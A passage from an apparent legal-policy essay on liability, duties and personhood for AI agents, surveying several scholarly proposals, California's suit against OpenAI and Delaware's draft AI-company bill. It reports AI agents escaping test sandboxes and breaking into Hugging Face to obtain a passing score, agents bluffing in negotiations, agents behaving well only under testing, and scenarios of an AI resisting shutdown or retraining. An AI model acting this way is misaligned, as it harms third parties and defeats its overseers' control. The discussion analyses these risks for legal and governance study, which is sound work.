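- Attribution: whose act, and whose intent, should its conduct count as?
- Governance: how should society reduce the harm and pay for it, through liability rules, regulation or insurance?

Their answer on status is no, and they think courts can work on the other two without revisiting it. Gervais and Nay reject the objection that attributing intent to a machine makes it a person in all but name. Personhood, they argue, has consequences throughout the law, whereas courts can attribute intent in one area at a time, so conduct could count as intentional in a tort claim but not in a criminal trial. Attribution also leaves liability with people and companies, and gives the machine no right to sue or own property. In Anderson v. TikTok, for example, a US appeals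 court treated the recommendations selected by TikTok's algorithm as TikTok's own expression, and the company had to answer the claim.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

1. Autonomy and initiative: how far the system chose its own actions and methods, beyond what people told it to do.
2. Goal persistence: whether it kept working towards an objective and adapted when something got in the way.
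3. Inducement of reliance: whether its makers designed it to win people's trust or emotional attachment.
4. Opacity: whether anyone, including its designers, can explain what it did.
5. Deployment context: whether it worked in a high-risk field such as health care or finance, or with vulnerable people such as children.

Only the first two factors describe the machine's own behaviour. The others concern what its makers encouraged, how hard proof would be, and who might get hurt. This is consistent with treating intent as a tool, but it has the odd result that a system's conduct counts as more "intentional" when nobody can explain it. The factors also have no weights and no threshold, so two judges could apply them to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

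Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on the first two factors. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the test environment created obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached a deal every time, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints during the negotiations.

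This evidence is modest because an AI system, Claude Code, set up and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance, and the article reports no comparison with people or simpler software. The results are most useful for showing what companies should expect, since a business that has read about agents bluffing in negotiations cannot easily claim surprise when its own agent bluffs.

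### Where the two papers disagree

Ayres and Balkin, like Gervais and Nay, want a person or company to answer for what a machine does. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of scholars who deny that machines can have intentions and so trace everything back to a human. They think this position underestimates how freely courts already construct intent. The criticism is only partly fair, because Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs, and Gervais and Nay cite them for that idea elsewhere in the article. The two pairs differ mainly in that Ayres and Balkin would apply their presumption to every program, while Gervais and Nay would decide case by case.

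The disagreement matters most in criminal law. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people behind an AI program to a standard of reasonableness, even where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely. Taken literally, this would let the state punish people for ordinary carelessness, though Ayres and Balkin do not work through a criminal case.

Gervais and Nay would convict only people who knew of a serious and unjustifiable risk and released the system anyway, or who deliberately avoided finding out. They also suggest new offences of endangering the public by reckless deployment, which would apply even if no one was harmed. Otherwise they would leave most AI harm to civil courts and regulators. Their position is safer because a careless person who has to pay compensation suffers much less than one who goes to prison.

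### Treating the company as an employer

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work, and Gervais and Nay would extend this rule to AI agents. An agent's instructions would determine the scope of its work. If a company tells an agent to "negotiate the best available terms", the scope is wide, and the company bears the risk of whatever the agent does to carry out that instruction. Giving an agent more autonomy would therefore increase the company's liability. Gervais and Nay think this is reasonable because the company usually knows more than outsiders about what its system can do.

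Existing law gives this proposal less support than it gives the rest of their case. An AI agent is an object, so it commits no wrong that could be attributed to the company. Judges would have to ask whether the same conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. That would be a change in the law, though a fairly small one, and Ayres and Balkin's principle about replacing humans with machines is a good reason to make it.

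In a dispute over the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI could argue that its agents had abandoned their work altogether, since it had confined them to sandboxes and some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face could reply that the agents' work was to get a passing score, and that they broke in to get one. Gervais and Nay define scope so broadly that Hugging Face would probably win.

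### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the break-in, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, is testing whether general laws can deal with this kind of harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two such laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

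The state calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and bases its case on the company's decisions. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, left out safeguards during testing, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI was assuring the public at the time that it kept its tests under strict control. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

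To win under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove at least one of the three kinds of forbidden practice. Deception looks the easiest to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what the company did.

Nuisance looks harder to prove, because the state has to show interference with a right that the public shares, and the July attack was on a single company, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The state therefore points to a wider pattern, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also argues that a future escape could put anything connected to the internet at risk. Neither ground requires a court to decide whether an AI system can intend something.

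*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. That other labs share the problem may suggest OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but a court applying an objective standard can find that a whole industry has been careless.

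The state wants restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, court orders to end the practices and the nuisance, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though counting every customer whom OpenAI misled could produce a far larger sum. The orders would matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The suit does not seek compensation for Hugging Face's losses.

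The case is still at an early stage, and as of early December the complaint was the latest reported filing. Bonta announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The state says that OpenAI has responded with little beyond public material and redacted messages. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

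Campaign groups are trying to use the Unfair Competition Law more ambitiously. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems they cannot reliably control, and argue that the companies "must be stopped". If a judge took that literally, a general business law could produce something like the ban that Russell and his co-authors want, without a legislative vote.

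### When several companies share control

Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it for sales work, a third runs it, and the system cheats a customer. Each company can blame the other two or the system. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers shape the model through its training and objectives, deployers choose the safeguards and who gets access, integrators decide how it fits into a business, and users decide how much to rely on it. If the law treats the system's conduct as intentional, none of them can use its autonomy as an excuse. Ayres and Balkin similarly compare the companies to firms that make a product together, each with a duty that fits its role.

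This helps a court decide whose conduct to examine, but not how much each company should pay. It also works badly if every company did its part reasonably and the harm came from the combination. Defenders of existing law can point to joint liability, an old rule that can let a victim collect the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide the cost among themselves. The victim doesn't have to work out each company's share, but still has to show that at least one is liable.

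### When the operator is missing or cannot pay

Identifying the right defendant does not help a victim if that defendant has disappeared or gone bankrupt. Ayres and Balkin would let the victim sue a company that hosts a program for others if it failed to make the program reasonably safe, and would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse. A victim who cannot find an anonymous user might therefore sue the company whose servers ran the agent. If the user downloaded the model and ran it at home, however, there is no host to sue, and the developer may be abroad or may have taken reasonable care.

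Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds. A fund can pay a victim even if nobody finds the person responsible, as funds in many countries already do for people hit by untraced drivers. These measures may not cover very large losses. The campaign groups' complaint cites a November 2026 share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Defenders of existing law can fairly answer that no rule about who should pay can solve that problem, and that preventing such incidents is a job for regulation.

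### When nobody was careless

In the defamation example, B gets nothing from a company that took every reasonable precaution. One reply is that negligence law has always had this result. A driver who crashes because of a sudden, unpredictable illness is usually not liable either. Another reply is that such cases should become rarer, since every documented incident makes it harder for companies to say they could not have known what their agents might do.

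The best reply is to stop requiring fault. Ayres and Balkin mention strict liability as one possible standard. Gervais and Nay accept that fault will often be too hard to prove when systems are opaque and widely used, and would make the businesses behind those systems bear the cost. Strict liability and compulsory insurance are familiar kinds of law, but applying them to AI would often take new legislation, which changes what it means to say that existing law is enough.

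Ayres and Balkin cite the example of a December 2023 US Senate bill on AI in finance. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain breaches of securities law, and made the person responsible for the system liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A rule like this would address the Law Commission's hypothetical case of a company whose AI system learns to lie to investors, because the company would have to show what precautions it had taken. That Congress did not pass the bill.

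Some harm would still go unpunished, since a prosecutor who has to prove that somebody knew of a risk will fail if nobody did. Gervais and Nay accept this because they think stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would damage the credibility of criminal law.

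## The view that AI agents need duties but not personhood

Scholars who think existing law is enough focus on the people behind the machine. Others doubt that this will work once agents plan for days, recruit other agents and choose their own methods. They want the law to address agents' own conduct by setting rules for it, making each agent traceable and perhaps placing duties on agents. Most of them would not give agents rights.

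### What delegation teaches

Anyone who hands work to someone else gains time or skill but loses some control. Economists study the harm this can cause as the principal-agent problem, and the common law of agency sets duties that limit it. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses both the economics and the law to work out what can go wrong with AI agents.

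Kolt borrows the law's vocabulary but does not say that AI agents are legal agents. Russell also warns against confusing the two. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, computer programs are "at present" only instruments of the people who use them. Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

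The user cannot tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant is any good at retail, and may not know afterwards whether it made the money honestly. A human agent must pass on important facts that they know or should know. That rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what information a model has or whether it reports that information accurately.

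The instruction also leaves many choices open, such as what to sell, to whom and how to advertise. The law expects a human agent to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, as Russell proposes, so that they ask more often, though each question takes some of the time the user hoped to save.

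A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, and so may not make a secret profit from the job, help the other side of a deal, or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. An AI agent could fail to meet this standard without having any interests of its own, for instance by using a customer's data to train new models for its developer.

An agent can also delegate its work to a subagent. A human agent may normally appoint one only if the principal agrees, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. Nobody at OpenAI had agreed to let the agents in the July 2026 incident delegate work to each other, so human agents who did the same would have broken this rule.

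### Why pay, monitoring and punishment work poorly

Employers usually deal with these problems by paying people for good work, watching them and punishing bad behaviour. Kolt doubts that any of these methods works well on AI agents.

A bonus does not motivate an AI agent unless its developers built it to seek money. An agent built that way would have a reason to compete with its own user, which is the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which pay does not fix.

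The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit that last point well, since the agents were very competent and were pursuing a score. It also suggests that AI agents have something like pay. Reward during training shapes an agent's behavior much as wages shape an employee's, but the developer sets that reward long before a user gives any instructions.

AI agents are hard to monitor. A person cannot check every step of an agent that works far faster than people do, and may not recognise a harmful step if it is unlike anything a human would try. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and people who trust them may become less careful. Even when monitoring finds a problem, somebody still has to act on it.

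A principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, or damage their reputation. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Fines and prison do not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom. If developers built one that valued its freedom, it would have more reason to resist being switched off.

All this concerns deterring the machine. Companies still respond to fines and lost customers, and Kolt relies on that in his own proposals.

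### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Kolt offers three principles for new law and new technology. One is inclusivity, which means that an agent should serve more than its user's interests. The retail agent, for example, might please its user by charging some customers unfairly high prices or buying from suppliers that pollute. Kolt points to trustees, who may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially, but he leaves open whose interests an AI agent should serve and how to weigh them. This makes inclusivity the hardest of his principles to enforce, because a judge cannot tell whether an agent has failed society without some account of what the agent owed it.

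Visibility is more practical. Kolt discusses identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, continuous tracking, and logs of each agent's actions. He also wants outside auditors to see more of the underlying models, including their code and training data. AI agents can record their work in more detail than any employee would. Developers can also read the reasoning that agents write down, though it may not reflect how the agents reach their decisions. The investigators at OpenAI relied on such records to reconstruct the July attack.

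On liability, Kolt is close to the defenders of existing law. He would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He warns against copying agency law too literally, because a principal's liability tends to shrink as their control does, so a company could protect itself by supervising its agents less. He prefers the agency law rule that makes a principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent.

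He is also wary of the rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care, though it sounds sensible for a medical or legal AI agent. Large developers might respond by selling only general-purpose agents, leaving the specialised ones to smaller companies that can afford less safety work.

### Law-following AI

Kolt's proposals put legal liability on people and companies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) would also put duties on the AI agent itself. They propose a category called the "legal actor", an entity that owes duties and whose acts the law treats as its own, whether or not it has any rights. The law already treats small children in the opposite way, giving them rights but few duties.

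On this view, an AI agent qualifies for legal duties because it can reason about the law and change its behaviour to comply. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

An AI agent can be loyal to its principal and still break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it obeys the law only when this helps its principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They expect demand for such agents. An AI henchman would not betray its principal for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory.

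Supporters of this view want the law to require developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. Human agents are one precedent, since their duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Companies are a closer one, because the law shapes them from the start instead of only punishing them later. States grant company charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors breach their duties if they deliberately make it break the law.

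The case for giving AI agents legal duties is strongest when they do government work. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by withholding his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden under a civil rights statute. If an AI agent runs the prison and deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The statute applies only to a "person", the staff did not know they were being deceived, and the state may be immune. Officials who refuse unlawful orders can also hinder a would-be dictator, and replacing them with AI agents that obey such orders would remove that check.

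The proposal requires AI agents to obey a core set of laws, which would probably include central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. It does not demand perfect obedience to every law, and it lets agents take some legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far it should extend to private business.

### One instruction

Suppose a factory manager tells the company's AI agent to cut $200,000 from annual waste disposal costs. The agent finds it could save the whole amount by listing toxic solvents as ordinary rubbish on the official forms. Inspectors catch one such fraud in ten, and the fine is $1 million.

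A henchman would compare the saving with the expected fine, which is

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

and falsify the forms. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $2 million. If the henchman were good enough at hiding evidence to halve the chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 million.

A law-following agent would refuse to falsify the forms whatever the odds, even if the manager insisted. It could still look for lawful ways to save money, such as hiring a cheaper licensed contractor. If those saved only $80,000, the manager would have to accept that.

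O'Keefe and colleagues list possible duties for the people involved but do not settle on a particular set. The developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law. Neighbours harmed by the solvents could then sue the developer if it had never tested whether its agent would falsify records to meet a target. A stricter law would require the developer to pass such a test before release, and a milder one would require it to publish which laws its agents follow and how reliably.

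The factory's owner, which deployed the agent, might be strictly liable if the agent turned out not to be law-following. The manager, as the user, might be liable only if she knew the agent was not law-following. She would not be liable under such a rule if she asked for savings and had no reason to distrust the agent. If she ordered the false forms and the agent produced them, ordinary criminal law could treat the agent as her tool.

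### Registering and identifying agents

Duties for developers and users are little help to a victim who cannot find out whose agent did the damage. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and the MIT economist Andrew Koh address this problem in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), as part of a wider discussion of the institutions a market needs when AI agents do much of the buying and selling. They share Russell's view that developers cannot state an objective completely, and compare developers' instructions to a contract that cannot cover every case. They propose giving agents identities, registering them and keeping records, and discuss legal personhood as a separate route.

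Hadfield (2026) gives the broader reason in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Most debate about governing AI concerns which rules to adopt, but governments also need systems for making and applying them. One such system would register and identify agents. The others are a register of the most advanced models and a market in which private companies develop and supply regulatory services.

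Hadfield also co-hosted a workshop in August 2026 that informed AI Frontiers' *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents*. The article supports agent IDs so that investigators can trace harm to the responsible party. It also considers restricting what agents can do in the financial system, so that a rogue agent could not easily acquire large sums.

Software companies already have ways for agents to prove that they may enter a system. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods show technical permission but do not establish who is legally responsible. The paper proposes registering each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Because registration treats AI systems as objects, a legislature could adopt it without recognizing AI agents as legal actors.

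This view does have to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* observes that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single agent may already consist of several running copies of different models. At a minimum, the paper requires "thin" identification, which ties every action to a human principal. This would have added little in July 2026, when OpenAI was known to be responsible for all the agents, but it would matter a great deal for an agent whose owner was hiding.

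US Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act of 2026 would take a step in this direction. It would make consumer agents keep records and act only on documented, limited authorisation that the user can withdraw, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

Criminals will not register their agents. Blycha and colleagues answer that organisations should admit only registered ones. That would hinder an unregistered agent that needs to open an account or buy something, but it would not stop one that breaks in, as OpenAI's agents did.

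### Grades between tool and person

Some scholars would replace the division between persons and objects with a scale. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social ties and thinking. They then use the scores to assign the system to one of three grades.

| Grade | Scores | Examples | Legal treatment |
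|---|---|---|---|
| Confined actor | Moderate or deep on one or two dimensions, with minimal social ties | Factory robot arm, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially aware interactor | At least moderate on three or more, including social ties | AI tutor, care robot | Duties of care for makers and deployers, and limited rights for the system |
| Integrated agent | Deep on all four, with long-term goals of its own | Possible future general AI | Qualified legal personhood |

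A system's grade can change. A cleaning robot might become an old person's main companion without any change to its software, so Ning and Ding want systems reassessed after major updates, after a set period such as a year, or when people report a change in the relationship. Reassessment gives the grades an advantage over a label fixed at the point of sale.

But the upper grades include rights as well as duties. The middle grade already includes protection against "arbitrary deactivation", which could make it harder to switch off a faulty machine quickly.

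The scale also gives most weight to social ties, which are a poor guide to danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and no relationships with people. They would probably be placed in the lowest grade, with the robot arm, no matter how high they scored for computing and thinking. Ning and Ding assume that failures in that grade come from specific technical faults that investigators can trace. A scale built around attachment may suit care robots, but a legislature worried about agents like OpenAI's would need a different measure.

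### Whether a duty without assets is empty

A duty may seem to mean little if nobody can punish the one who owes it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, makes this case by pointing out that AI agents have no property to pay with, no licence to lose and no bodily freedom to take away. A developer can program an agent to act dutifully, but this does not create a legal duty.

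O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the design of the agent and on penalties for people. The agent's duty is a standard that guides developers and that courts can use to judge the agent's behaviour. Placing the duty on developers alone would be simpler. The advantage of placing it on the agent is that a legal actor, unlike an object, can commit a wrong, so the rule that employers answer for their employees' wrongs could apply with little change.

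This still does not provide money to pay for harm. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a surety bond, a guarantee that can pay for harm up to a set amount, so the agent would not have to own anything. Other scholars propose creating companies to hold an AI system's assets. Immunity is a separate problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government directly when its AI henchmen harm them.

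A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to make agents follow the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that current training methods often fail. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited illegal acts before the July 2026 attack. They therefore want agents to pass a test before taking sensitive jobs. But Kolt, Hadfield, Russell and their co-authors warned in *Science* that a sufficiently capable agent may behave well only during the test. The test would then be least reliable for the most capable agents, which most need testing.

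### Divided loyalties

A human agent normally serves one principal unless everyone involved agrees otherwise, but an AI agent's behaviour may depend on several companies as well as its user. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency that uses AI agents to represent new authors. The law would require a subagent in that role to put the author's interests above the agency's. The AI agent cannot be relied on to do that, because the developer's instructions override the user's.

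The customer may not know about the conflict, because a developer can give a shopping agent hidden instructions to favour shops that share their revenue with the developer. The Regulatory Review reports that Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls such developers "shadow principals" and wants to adapt the duty of loyalty to account for them.

Some division of loyalty is desirable, since an agent loyal only to its user would be a henchman. Law-following AI puts the law above every principal, which settles one conflict, but it does not rank the principals against one another, and the shopping agent may not be breaking any law. Kolt discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, also in The Regulatory Review's survey, argue that technical controls may already restrain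 AI agents more strongly than the law restrains human agents. They want AI agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes.

An explanation helps only if it is honest, and the company with the conflict of interest designs the system that gives it. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the provider is the only plausible agent in law and should take full responsibility for what its software does. This works better in the shopping case, because the provider knows about the hidden payments and can pay compensation. But the paper warns that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or keep customers out of court. For the duty to have much effect, a legislature would have to bar such terms.

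### Building unclear law into a machine

Falsifying waste forms is an easy case because the law is clear. Much of a company's legal work concerns acts whose legality is uncertain, such as an aggressive way to reduce tax. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, and many thought this hopeless. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can read laws as they stand. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better reading does not help where the law is unsettled.

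An agent could act on its own interpretation of the law, but it might reach eccentric conclusions, and many copies would act on them at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide. This ties the agent to a human authority, but some rules that bind governments rarely come before a court.

An agent predicting whether an act is lawful must also disregard its own ability to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or obtain a pardon. Federal judges in the United States already work under a similar limit. When they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule, they may not base the prediction on one of its members taking bribes.

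O'Keefe and colleagues have not decided how much legal risk an agent should take. If it refuses whenever there is any doubt, companies will find it useless and look for one that is willing to break the law. If it acts when there is an even chance that the action is illegal, it will break the law often. Human lawyers face the same choice, but they don't all make the same mistakes. If every agent followed the latest ruling, a single judge could change the behaviour of all of them overnight, even if the ruling was mistaken. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, could hear such disputes first.

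## Legal personhood for AI systems, for and against

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a "legal actor" that would have duties but no rights. A legal person normally has both, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court. Most legislatures could make AI systems persons of some kind, as they already do with companies, and the dispute is about whether they should.

Two different proposals are called AI personhood. One would create fictional legal persons, like companies, because having something to sue or trade with would be convenient. The other would give legal identity to some future AI systems because of what they are. Alexander and colleagues point out that these proposals need different arguments, since only the first can rest on convenience.

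### Which AI did it?

Any law that treats an AI agent as a person must define where one agent ends and another begins. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib illustrate the difficulty in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, brings in agents built on other companies' models and consults an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents that probed for routes no longer exist. An agent calling itself a particular build of Claude approved one of those routes, but nobody admits to running it.

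The Claudes in this story could count as one agent, because they started as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. That question can stay open if the law's only aim is to find the human responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will also need to influence AI agents directly, since agents working alone for long periods will make many decisions that no human sees. A penalty deters only if it falls on whoever is deciding whether to do the harm, so the law needs what they call "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals.

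Humans are easy to identify as legal persons because each person's goals belong to one body. A single conversation with an AI model can move between chips in different countries, and copies of the same model may work together or against each other. In the July 2026 attack, about 700 agents took part and a few refused. Penalizing the underlying model would also have penalized the agents that refused, and no running copies would have been left to penalize once the test ended.

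### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes that the law should give AI systems a reason to sort themselves, rather than try to count them. It would do this through the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a fictional legal person that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

An A-corp acts by using a secure digital certificate, and an action without the certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant other agents narrow permissions, such as permission to spend up to a certain amount. Every authorised action can therefore be traced to a named owner.

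Money drives this sorting because an AI system needs computing power, and usually other resources, whatever its goals. If a manager shares the certificate with an agent whose goals differ from its own, that agent may empty the account. Managers therefore have a reason to be careful, and A-corps with careless managers run out of money and close. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals. Such an A-corp would avoid causing harm even if none of its AI systems cared about the law, because it would have to pay damages out of the money it needs.

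How well this works depends on how much the A-corp has to lose. Suppose it could gain $300,000 from a shortcut that would do $1 million of damage, and the victim has a 40% chance of winning in court. For an A-corp with $2 million, the expected cost is

0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000,

so the shortcut isn't worth it. An A-corp with $200,000 would have $500,000 after taking the shortcut and could not lose more than that. Its expected cost is

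0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000,

so it goes ahead. With these numbers, any A-corp that starts with less than $450,000 would take the shortcut. A legislature would therefore have to require a minimum amount of capital, and stop A-corps from moving their money elsewhere before a claim arrives.

No A-corp exists yet, and the prediction that bad ones would die out is about the long run. Until then, their victims would bear some of the losses. The deterrent would also have done little in July 2026, because OpenAI was supplying the agents' computing power and a fine would not have taken away the passing score they were pursuing.

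*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) suggests that the law could allow claims against AI agents whose owners nobody can find. The idea is inspired by the old action against a ship, in which a court can sell the ship to pay the claims. Like the Law Commission, the paper treats personhood as a bundle, so an agent would get only the parts that solve a practical problem. But a ship is a single valuable object, whereas seizing one copy of an AI agent leaves the others running and raises no money for the victim. This is a good reason to attach the claim to an account, as the A-corp does.

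### Trading with machines

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) gives another reason for letting AI systems own things. Salib and Goldstein imagine a very capable system whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system, expecting this, would want to disable them first. Each side has a reason to attack even though both would be better off at peace.

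Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, open conflict is worth 1 to each, and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). So both attack, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

Now suppose the system can own property and enforce contracts, and the resulting trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace. Peace is now worth 5 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. According to Salib and Goldstein, promising the system good treatment would not have the same effect, because the system would have little reason to believe the promise. Trade gives people a self-interested reason to keep their side of the bargain.

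This argument is serious and doesn't require anyone to believe that machines have feelings, but it has two weaknesses. First, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace also requires trust. Second, the gains from trade have to last. If the system learned to do for itself everything it used to buy from people, and the gain fell below 1, attacking would again be the better choice, and property rights would by then have helped the system build up resources. Russell's answer would be not to build a machine with goals of its own.

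### Delaware's draft bill

The closest legislative proposal to an A-corp is the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters far outside the state. Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state legislature. She also describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna already sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff.

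An AIC would have one owner, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business, and an AI agent as its manager. The state would admit AICs to a supervised 30-month trial. The agent would have to record everything it did, and the owner would have to be able to shut it down. An AIC could not run a bank or own another AIC.

Little of this gives rights to the AI agent. The draft's definition of "person" includes AI agents only where it refers to the manager. The company owns the property and can sue in its own name, but only the owner can start such a lawsuit. The owner can also dissolve the company at any time. In Alexander and colleagues' terms, the AIC is a fictional legal person and the agent running it is still an object.

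The draft's most contentious part protects the owner. If the AIC had enough capital when it caused the harm, the owner would not have to pay merely because the company was acting as the owner's instrument or agent. "Enough" means, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its debts plus a minimum sum set by Delaware's Secretary of State. The owner loses this protection if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or should have known that the company was doing business outside its stated purpose.

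Suppose the minimum is $1 million and an AIC has assets of $3 million, including $1 million in cash, and debts of $1.5 million. It meets the test because its assets exceed the $2.5 million total of its debts and the minimum. If its agent then causes $20 million of damage, the company has $3 million to meet debts and claims of $21.5 million, and the victims don't get most of the compensation they are owed.

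Another clause seems to conflict with this protection. It requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC always has enough capital, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, it would make the owner in this example pay in more than $19.5 million, which would remove nearly all of the protection. The legislature should settle which clause prevails before the first large claim, because that determines whether an AIC mainly protects its victims or its owner.

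The proposal's main public advocates are John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI agents for legal work, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee that runs the AIC trial. Their Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), presents the AIC as a way to create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". *The Phantom Agent*, which Nay wrote with Gervais, rejects personhood for AI systems. The two positions are consistent as long as the legal person is the company rather than the agent.

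Both advocates have an interest in the scheme, so outside scrutiny matters. Quinn reports that, under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records companies submit. On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

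### Hiding behind an artificial person

The best-known objection to fictional personhood is that people would use it to avoid paying for harm. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised it in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), warning that a company could arrange for an artificial person to take the blame in its place, and that the artificial person might then have no money and be impossible to punish.

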